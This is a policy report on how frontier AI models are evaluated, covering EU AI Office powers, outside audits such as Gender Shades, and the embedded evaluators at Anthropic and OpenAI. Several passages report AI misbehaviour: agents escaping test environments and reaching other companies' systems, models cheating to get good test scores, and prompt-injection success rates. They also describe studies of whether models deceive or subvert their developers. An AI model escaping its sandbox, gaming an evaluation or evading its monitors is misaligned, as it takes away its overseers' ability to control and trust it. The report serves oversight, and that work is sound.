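*Article 92* of the AI Act, reproduced by the European Commission, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two reasons. It can check whether the provider is obeying the Act, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk to the EU, without requesting information first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this second kind of evaluation as following an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts who advise the AI Office. Article 92 is broader and mentions an alert only as an example.

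An evaluation would go roughly like this:

1. The AI Office consults the AI Board, on which the EU's member states sit.
2. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards.
3. The Commission formally requests access. It has to give its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.
4. The AI Office's staff or appointed experts examine the model.
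5. If they find a problem, the Commission can ask the provider to fix it or restrict the model's availability.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the European Commission can demand. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, which together go beyond white-box access. It can also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and can set a minimum connection speed, so a provider could not technically comply by offering a connection too slow for testing.

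The Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This helps to keep the tests secret, but the provider still knows about the evaluation in advance because it has to give the evaluators access.

### The price of refusing

A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3 per cent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

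A fine would not produce the access, and a rich company might prefer to pay it. The Commission's power over sales is probably the stronger threat. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the Commission can ultimately have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. In urgent cases, it can also temporarily keep a model off the market if there is initial evidence that the provider has broken the law.

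However, Euronews (2026) reported in July that technology companies dispute whether the rules apply before a model goes on sale. If the companies are right, the Commission might be unable to demand access until a model is released, whereas AISI often tests models before release by agreement. The Commission evidently thinks it can act sooner, since its regulation allows it to stop a model from reaching the market, but a court may have to settle the question.

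### Appointing the experts

The Commission can appoint experts in three ways, none of which lets the provider choose the expert. It can publish a call for applicants, and may use the call to build a standing list from which it later picks experts without another selection procedure. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also buy the work through public procurement.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company. It also considers contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months and earlier evaluations for the Commission, though it is unclear from the regulation whether those evaluations should help or harm a candidate. Appointed experts must declare their interests and have, or have access to, adequate information security. An academic working alone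 could find the security requirement difficult to meet.

A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on those grounds only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. The provider therefore cannot veto an expert, whereas X could hire another firm after a critical audit under the Digital Services Act.

The rules on later employment are oddly uneven. If a provider faces a fine, its outside lawyers and technical advisers may see confidential documents in the Commission's file. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with that provider or one of its competitors within three years of the end of the investigation. The regulation contains no similar duty for the experts who evaluated the model. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company could start work there soon after finishing the evaluation.

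### The scientific panel

The European Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel for two years on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets 60 as the maximum. It also gives each EU member state, and each other country in the European Economic Area, between one and three members if it has suitable applicants. At least four-fifths of the panel must be nationals of these countries, which leaves at most 12 places for other nationals. This could exclude some good candidates, because most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU.

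Members serve as individuals. During their term they cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare their interests, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations. These conditions are stricter than any that AISI is known to apply to its ties with developers.

The Commission reimburses panel members' travel and pays them for tasks that the AI Office requests. Members can also prepare an alert on their own initiative. This is the panel's most independent work, but it is apparently unpaid, since the rules do not provide a fee for it.

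The panel can warn the AI Office about a risk by sending a "qualified alert" if a majority of its members vote for it, which means 31 people if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to close the alert or start a measure, such as an information request or an evaluation. It can ask for more information first, and the two weeks begin only when the alert is complete.

The panel cannot question a provider directly. If a third of the members agree, the member leading a task can ask the AI Office to obtain information from a provider, but the AI Office can decline. Only that member and the two colleagues assigned to the task may see what the provider sends, so up to 57 members might have to vote on an alert without seeing its most important evidence. These rules protect trade secrets, but they also make the panel unlikely to give quick warnings about unreleased models.

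### Evaluators whom the providers engage

Most outside testing under the Act is meant to happen without an Article 92 evaluation. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the EU, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Arab48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies that have signed it. Providers that have not signed must show that they comply in some other way.

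For models with systemic risk, the Code requires testing by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" as well as by the provider's own staff. The provider selects and engages these evaluators, and must send any reports they produce to the AI Office with its own report on the model.

Providers need an independent assessment only in the scenarios the Code specifies, as Koivula and Tlaie note. The Commission's descriptions of the Act itself differ in strength. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in November that providers of very capable models are obliged to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In its July action plan, the Commission had said more cautiously that the Act highlights outside evaluation "as appropriate". The difference matters most for companies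 that haven't signed the Code.

The standard for evaluators' qualifications and independence is also unsettled. The AI Office invited specialists to a workshop to develop requirements for the Code's evaluators, explaining that evaluations would not be credible without suitable requirements (European Commission). In July 2026 the Commission had still only promised to propose criteria. Until it does, providers have considerable room to decide whether an evaluator is good enough.

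The criteria will need to cover more than fees. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some evaluators may hold shares they cannot yet sell in AI companies where they used to work, so a damaging report could cost them money even if the auditee pays them nothing. Many evaluators are also small organisations that could become dependent on one large client.

The Commission plans to support a new European evaluation centre from 2027, partly to give providers the option of a European evaluator and partly to help the AI Office with its regulatory work. These roles could conflict because, if providers can choose whether to use the centre, it will have some reason to please them, even though the EU set it up. The plan does not make clear who would pay for each evaluation.

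### Powers used since August

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

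On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped test environments and reached other companies' systems. The companies had reported incidents, but Virkkunen said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This seriously limits information requests, because a provider can answer honestly and still leave out an incident it has not noticed. Evaluators with access to the model and its records might find it.

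| Power | What the law allows | Known use by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | Demand documents and answers | Two sets in August, more questions in November |
| Panel alerts | Make the AI Office decide whether to act | None |
| Evaluations | Test a model with employee-level access or deeper | None |
| Appointed experts | Evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf | None, though contractors provide technical support |
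| Penalties | Fine a provider or restrict its model | None |

The Commission could keep an early evaluation confidential, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that nothing has happened. But others also saw the stronger powers as unused. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also argued that the EU needs to check what providers declare about themselves.

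The powers had been in force for less than four months, so it is too early to call them a failure. Fining X under the Digital Services Act took two years, but that would be much too slow for AI models.

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. This was the EU's only known access to Mythos in this period, and it did not come through Article 92. Anthropic made the offer before August, while the Commission still could not compel anyone to provide access.

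### Staff and contractors

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff as that unit has staff in total, and AISI does not have to enforce a law. The AI Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. One adviser will not make up for this difference in staff, so the AI Office would probably need outside help with any large evaluation.

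The European Commission has already hired some experts. Their contracts come from a tender worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a notice of the tender, divides the work into six lots. Five cover dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and risks to society. The sixth provides software for testing AI agents.

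The contractors for the five risk lots help the AI Office set thresholds and develop tests that only the Commission will have. They also carry out complex evaluations on demand, such as studies of how much a model improves people's ability to do something dangerous. They are publicly appointed auditors who can help with the first two steps of an audit, developing and collecting, while the Commission decides what to do with the results.

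FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the weapons lot for three years with SecureBio and SaferAI, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consultancy Technopolis leads the lot on risks to society, with partners including a Dutch research institute and academics from Leiden and Oxford (Technopolis Group, *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, 2026).

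SecureBio's role shows how hard it is to find experts without ties to AI developers. It also tested OpenAI's Astra model in 2026, with access that OpenAI granted. If the Commission wanted SecureBio to evaluate an OpenAI model under Article 92, it would have to consider any contract between SecureBio and OpenAI from the previous 12 months.

The budget of €9.08 million is small. Spread evenly over six lots and three years, it comes to about €500,000 per lot per year. At the prices Brundage and colleagues give, that would not cover one audit of their second grade. The contracts can pay for new tests and an occasional study, but hardly for a thorough evaluation of every important model.

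### How long appointment takes

The tender was open by 17 July 2025 and closed on 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). Technopolis started work in January 2026, so about six months passed between the tender and the first meeting. Appointing the panel took longer, about a year from the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). If the Commission had to repeat either process for each evaluation, it would be far slower than AISI, and its findings would come too late for a new model.

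The Commission can select experts before it needs them. A framework contract fixes the terms in advance, so the Commission can order work later without another tender. The notice for the €9.08 million tender does not specify whether its contracts take this form, but they provide for on-demand evaluations, which should have much the same effect. A standing list of experts would also help, though it is unclear whether the Commission has created one.

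Advance selection cannot remove all the delay. A contractor with no conflict of interest in January may sign an agreement with a provider in June, so the Commission would still have to check for conflicts before each evaluation. It would also have to request access and give the provider time to arrange it. These steps might take weeks but should not take another six months.

Panel members are probably the quickest experts to appoint, since the Commission has already vetted them and can choose them directly. But they serve part-time as individuals and are not allowed to delegate their duties. A few panel members could check a provider's evidence or direct a team, but by the estimates Stein and colleagues collected, they would be too few to test a high-stakes model themselves. For a large evaluation at short notice, the Commission would need contractors with staff already in place, and enough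 money to keep those contractors available.

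## Academics and civil society auditing from outside the companies

Academics and campaign groups can start testing any product that is on sale, whereas the European Commission has to consult a board, give reasons and set a deadline before it can evaluate a model. They have found serious faults that companies and a public body had missed, and some companies fixed them within months. But they have no access to unreleased models or internal records, and companies have threatened some of them with legal action.

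### Gender Shades

One of the best-known outside audits, from 2017, examined commercial software that predicted from a photograph whether a person was male or female. The software was much simpler than today's frontier models, but the case is useful because researchers later measured what the audit had changed.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 80 per cent of one standard collection of test photographs and 86 per cent of another. Software could therefore score well on these collections and still fail on darker faces. They assembled a new collection of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the photographs were freely available on government websites. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type.

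In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the photographs through software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, with the same black-box access as any customer.

| Company | Everyone | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% |

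The overall error rates did not show how much accuracy differed between groups. IBM's software misclassified one in three darker-skinned women but almost no lighter-skinned men. Some of the African photographs were of lower quality, which could have explained the gap, so the researchers separately analysed the South African photographs, which were about as sharp as the European ones. The error rates for darker-skinned women in those photographs were still between 24 and 36 per cent.

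The US standards agency NIST was already testing companies' face recognition software regularly. According to Raji and colleagues, it did not measure demographic differences until after Gender Shades, a study by two outside researchers. For years, it therefore missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. NIST had compared results by country of origin in a 2015 report on gender classification, but none of the ten locations in the report was in Africa or the Caribbean.

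### What the named companies did next

The researchers sent their results to the three companies on 19 December 2017, without telling any of them who the others were, and named the companies publicly in February 2018. They followed a custom from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw gives the maker time to fix it before telling the public.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and Microsoft and Face++ after about 190. Error rates for darker women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. At IBM it fell by only about half, from 34.4 to 16.7.

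The follow-up also covered two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's software misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 per cent. Their overall error rates were 8.7 and 6.6 per cent, while those of the companies named in the first study had fallen to between roughly 0.5 and 4.4 per cent.

Naming companies probably sped up the repairs, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from the Gujarat experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved since then. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose the two companies at random. They picked Kairos partly because it had publicly discussed Gender Shades, so the first audit had affected it too.

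Buolamwini was also measuring the effect of her own audit. That matters less than it would if she were judging something like a company's safety culture, because anyone with the same photographs could repeat the test. The companies did not have the photographs while they were updating their software, so they couldn't have trained on them directly, though they could have gathered similar pictures from the same parliaments.

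### Which audits lead to change

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) looked for such effects on a larger scale. It compared 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 with work by journalists, civil society, governments, law firms, and companies and their consultants. The table gives one example from each of five groups.

| Auditor | What it examined | What followed |
|---|---|---|
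| Academics | A widely used collection of images | Its creators withdrew it |
| Journalists (The Markup and ProPublica) | Facebook's targeted advertising, among other systems | A US settlement made Facebook stop using one tool for housing advertisements |
| Civil society (American Civil Liberties Union) | An Idaho algorithm that set welfare payments for disabled people | A court stopped the cuts |
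| Public body (UK Information Commissioner) | TikTok's use of children's data | A £12.7 million fine |
| Consultancy (ORCAA) | Hiring software from HireVue, which commissioned the audit | HireVue announced changes, but only after a campaign group complained to a US regulator |

Journalists' audits had the most impact, and civil society groups often achieved a lot through the courts. The effects of academic audits were "often unclear". Birhane and colleagues think this is partly because academics write for other academics and tend to stop once they have measured a problem. About a third of the abstracts of academic audits of products, models and algorithms mentioned bias, but only 14 per cent mentioned accountability.

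The comparison is somewhat unfair to academics. Birhane and colleagues compared hundreds of ordinary conference papers with work from two of the most prominent news outlets and six prominent civil society organisations. The average newspaper story about an algorithm probably changes very little too. One of the researchers also worked at Data & Society, which the study lists among the civil society groups that carry out audits.

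Birhane and colleagues conclude that audits do better when they name a specific target, make a specific demand and reach people who can act on it, and that the type of auditor is not the main reason why some audits lead to change. In most of these examples, a court or regulator used its powers to act on evidence from outsiders, much as the Commission did when it fined X. Outsiders who audit frontier AI will likewise need a regulator willing to use their findings. The study's examples come mostly from advertising, hiring, welfare and surveillance, so they are a poor guide to how developers would respond to evidence of, for example, weapons-related abilities.

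A company can also use an outside audit for its own purposes. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that give an impression of accountability without the substance. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, used a method borrowed from the American Civil Liberties Union to claim that it was "100% accurate". The claim did not address the main complaint against Clearview, which was how it had obtained people's photographs.

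### Legal protection and the reporting of flaws

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes in other fields, from organic food labels to nursing homes. All gave auditors some access to confidential information. Outside auditors of AI usually had none, which the researchers consider the most serious weakness of AI auditing. Apart from researchers vetted under the Digital Services Act, most outsiders still have no legal right to a company's internal data.

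Auditing a company's systems without being given access can be risky. Facebook told researchers at New York University to stop a study of its advertising that used data from volunteers. The German group AlgorithmWatch faced legal threats over its study of Instagram, and Clearview AI used subpoenas to demand information from civil society groups. American researchers also feared that companies would use an anti-hacking law against anyone who collected data from websites automatically. These cases all date from 2022 or earlier and concern platforms and facial recognition.

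Auditors of frontier AI can test a model's safeguards only by sending the kinds of request that the safeguards are meant to stop. A researcher who tries a hundred ways of getting instructions for a poison looks much like someone who plans to use it. A developer could reasonably suspend the account, or it could use its terms of service as an excuse to shut out a critic, and either would end the study.

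Raji and colleagues suggest that professional standards could define when auditors are protected from liability. Auditors who sold a company's information to a competitor or failed to protect people's privacy would lose their credentials. Journalists, law firms and public interest groups could qualify as well as academics, who may choose questions because they are novel.

How well protection for outside auditors works depends a lot on who decides which of them qualify. If each company decides, it can protect friendly researchers and leave critics unprotected. A public or professional body would be more independent, but someone who stumbles on a serious flaw is unlikely to have applied for accreditation beforehand. It would be better to protect people based on their conduct as well as their credentials. A law could cover anyone who tests in good faith, takes no more personal data than the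 test needs, and tells the company about a dangerous flaw before publishing it.

Outsiders also need somewhere to report what they find. Gender Shades had three companies to notify, and its findings were safe to publish. But someone who discovers a prompt that defeats the safeguards of several models has to warn every affected developer without revealing the prompt to attackers, and may not know whom to contact.

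Raji and colleagues propose a national system for reporting AI incidents, which regulators could use to decide what to audit. Some evidence suggests this would work, since complaints about American nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections. However, some people complain less than others. Residents of poorer neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to report problems with their streets. A regulator that audited only what people reported would neglect harms to people who don't know how to complain, and would receive no reports from outsiders about models they never see.

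### Academics

University academics are quite independent by the tests of selection and clearance, but many have other ties to technology companies. Birhane and colleagues found that many prominent academic audits were joint projects with large technology companies, usually about the companies' own systems, and rarely called for systemic change.

Even Gender Shades had such a tie. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's software did best of the three. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, which were still embarrassing for Microsoft, and the study explains its method in enough detail for others to check it. But a reader who saw only the list of authors could not have ruled out bias.

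Grants and free computing credits from AI companies could create a similar problem. Even though the company would not have chosen the academic as its auditor, an academic who needs its grant next year has a reason to soften criticism. A university could pay for a few runs of an existing test itself, but a laboratory would be much more dependent on a company if it needed the company's money to build something like AISI's hardest cyber test. Universities could at least require academics to disclose grants, credits and recent jobs with every audit they publish.

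Academic work is also slow. Gender Shades took about nine months from the tests to publication. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, about two months after it released the previous model, GPT-5.6, to the public on 9 July. Academics with only public access also had to start later than others. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI had first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request.

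A nine-month study of GPT-5.6 would therefore describe a superseded model. Academics can shorten the delay by publishing drafts before peer review. They can also design tests that others rerun on each new model, which stay useful as long as they are still difficult for models. The slow pace matters less when academics develop methods than when they judge a particular model.

Academics and civil society groups can audit companies' disclosures thoroughly from outside. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

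The fall may reflect changes to the index rather than greater secrecy, because the 2025 edition added questions about training data, usage and monitoring, and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index also measures openness, not safety, so a developer could score well by describing a dangerous model in detail. But the researchers need no access for this work, because they can see from outside what a company has not published.

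### Civil society and the AI Safety Index

Civil society groups can publish without waiting for a journal, and they are better than most academics at getting attention. Birhane and colleagues found that these groups have well-developed ways of publicising results but sometimes lack the skills for complicated quantitative tests. The groups in their sample studied surveillance technology more than any other kind of auditor did, because several of them exist to oppose it.

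The most prominent civil society scorecard for frontier AI is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies from public documents and a voluntary company survey. Seven volunteer reviewers, six of them academics, graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

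| Company | Overall grade | Previous grade (late 2025) | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F | D- |
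| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers companies' plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The reviewers called the existing efforts "entirely inadequate". They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this criticism. Any careful reader could compare a company's old and new policies, but few have time to do it for nine companies.

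Small differences between the grades mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, its previous grade. It would probably have kept that grade if one of the seven reviewers had marked it a third of a grade higher throughout. The institute publishes only the averages and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed or whether a C is the average of Bs and Ds.

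The scores also depend on which areas are included. The overall scores look like simple averages of the six areas, which would make existential safety a sixth of the total. A group that worries mainly about discrimination or privacy might well have left that area out, and Anthropic would then have got about a B-. It would still have come first, so the choice of areas affects how bad the industry looks more than the order at the top.

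The Future of Life Institute has an interest in AI companies getting poor grades, which help its case for regulation. In early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, according to its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. One of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which also campaigns for regulation. The grades could still be right, since people who think AI is dangerous may campaign for rules and grade harshly for the same honest reasons. But the institute chose the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers, and its donors may share its views. Comparing the grades with a second index from an organisation with different priorities would show how much this affects them.

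The more serious limitation is that the reviewers graded documents. They rated OpenAI highest for risk assessment partly because it had many outside testers, but they did not rerun those testers' tests. Their evidence also ended on 3 June 2026, too early to include AISI's unfavourable findings on Astra. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify that any particular model is safe in use.

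### What outsiders can find with public access

Outsiders can learn more by testing released models than by grading documents. For example, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the Frontier Hazard Tracker, from the startup Gray Swan, combines 17 tests of how models behave. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a good score 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In another, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model had to process. Within 15 attempts, they compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3 per cent.

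Gray Swan is a private company, but academics or a non-profit could run similar tests. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. It has also developed new tests with Nvidia, but still published Nvidia's poor result.

The table sets out which questions outsiders can answer when they have only a public product and published documents.

| Question | Can outsiders answer it? |
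|---|---|
| Does a released model work worse for some groups of people? | Yes |
| Can someone get round its safeguards? | Yes, if an attempt succeeds; failed attempts prove little |
| What has the company disclosed and promised? | Yes |
| Does the company keep its promises internally? | Rarely, and mainly through leaks, court cases or its own admissions |
| What could the model do without its safeguards? | Partly for models with public weights, hardly at all for others |
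| Is an unreleased or internal model dangerous? | No |
| Could thieves steal the model's weights? | No |

Models with public weights are an exception to the usual limits. Anyone with enough computing power can download such a model, train it further and examine its activations, so academics may have white-box access without needing permission. They still can't see the training data or how the company made its decisions. Exame notes that DeepSeek and Meta publish the weights of some models but score poorly on transparency.

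With other models, outsiders usually test the finished product with all its safeguards on, so they learn little about its abilities when it refuses a request. AISI avoided this problem in its cyber tests by running models without the developers' classifiers. A few non-profits, such as METR and Apollo Research, also get deeper or earlier access than the public, but by agreement with the developers.

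## Non-profit evaluators admitted by Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let a few outside organisations work inside their companies, where they can examine unreleased models and internal records. Most of these embedded evaluators are non-profits, but they are still company-selected auditors because each company decided whom to admit and on what terms.

The arrangements date from September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in independent evaluators and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic has come fairly close to giving one evaluator, METR, that level of access. OpenAI has not, and one of its evaluators has said so publicly.

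### METR at Anthropic

METR's team had started work by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' network architecture.

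Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers and could leak it. Anthropic generally tries to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. This exception could matter a lot if, for example, a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. The model would then be harder to monitor, and METR would need to know.

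METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can only require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can publicly object without revealing the redacted content.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.

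SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and freedom to publish. Some secrecy is sensible for that subject, but a right to approve the whole report goes further than removing dangerous details. Anthropic also works with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

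METR got its terms through hard bargaining. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR is well known and had publicly proposed its own conditions the day before, including private interviews with staff. A less prominent evaluator would probably have got worse terms.

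### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had previously let outsiders test early versions of models before release. The new programme also covers training and internal use, and divides the work among four organisations.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

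1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It can sample saved copies of the model from different stages of the run, transcripts of the model's attempts, and records from the systems that monitor it. METR chooses its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. The two have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring.

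Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. It will start in early December and hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Goodfire studies what happens inside models. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to auditing. If Goodfire helped repair a training run, it could not independently judge whether the repair had worked.

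The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, from October | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
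| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on each further request |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI | Approved researchers |
| Company's control over reports | Redactions in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information; a rule on what employees say | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
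| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | That it considers a redaction excessive | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its team will examine at least one such model, but that its public report can cover only released ones. The public will therefore learn least about the models that outsiders cannot otherwise test. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them but belongs to the organisation under assessment.

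Anthropic does not seem to have imposed a similar ban on METR. A METR report in November discussed three unreleased Anthropic models under code names, including when their training had finished.

Transluce acknowledges that its access in the pilot is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff it sends. OpenAI can reasonably use this power to check candidates for security and conflicts of interest, but it could also use it to keep out a known critic unless it has to justify each refusal.

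### What employees tell evaluators

Under an unusual rule, Apollo cannot publish information based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it, a step called attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week during training. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If the records are missing or incomplete, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI then decides whether the public hears about a failure that might embarrass the company.

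Some rule of this kind is defensible, because employees can be wrong, exaggerate or know only part of the story, and a careful auditor would check what they say anyway. But an auditor could also publish an unconfirmed account, labelled as such, with the company's reply. OpenAI's rule protects readers from employees' mistakes, but it also makes OpenAI the judge of some evidence against itself.

Apollo also has limited freedom to choose whom it talks to. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI has approved a list of employees Apollo may talk to, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is unlikely to reassure an employee with a serious complaint about management.

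Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and that embedded assessments have no established standards yet. It expects the relationships to deepen.

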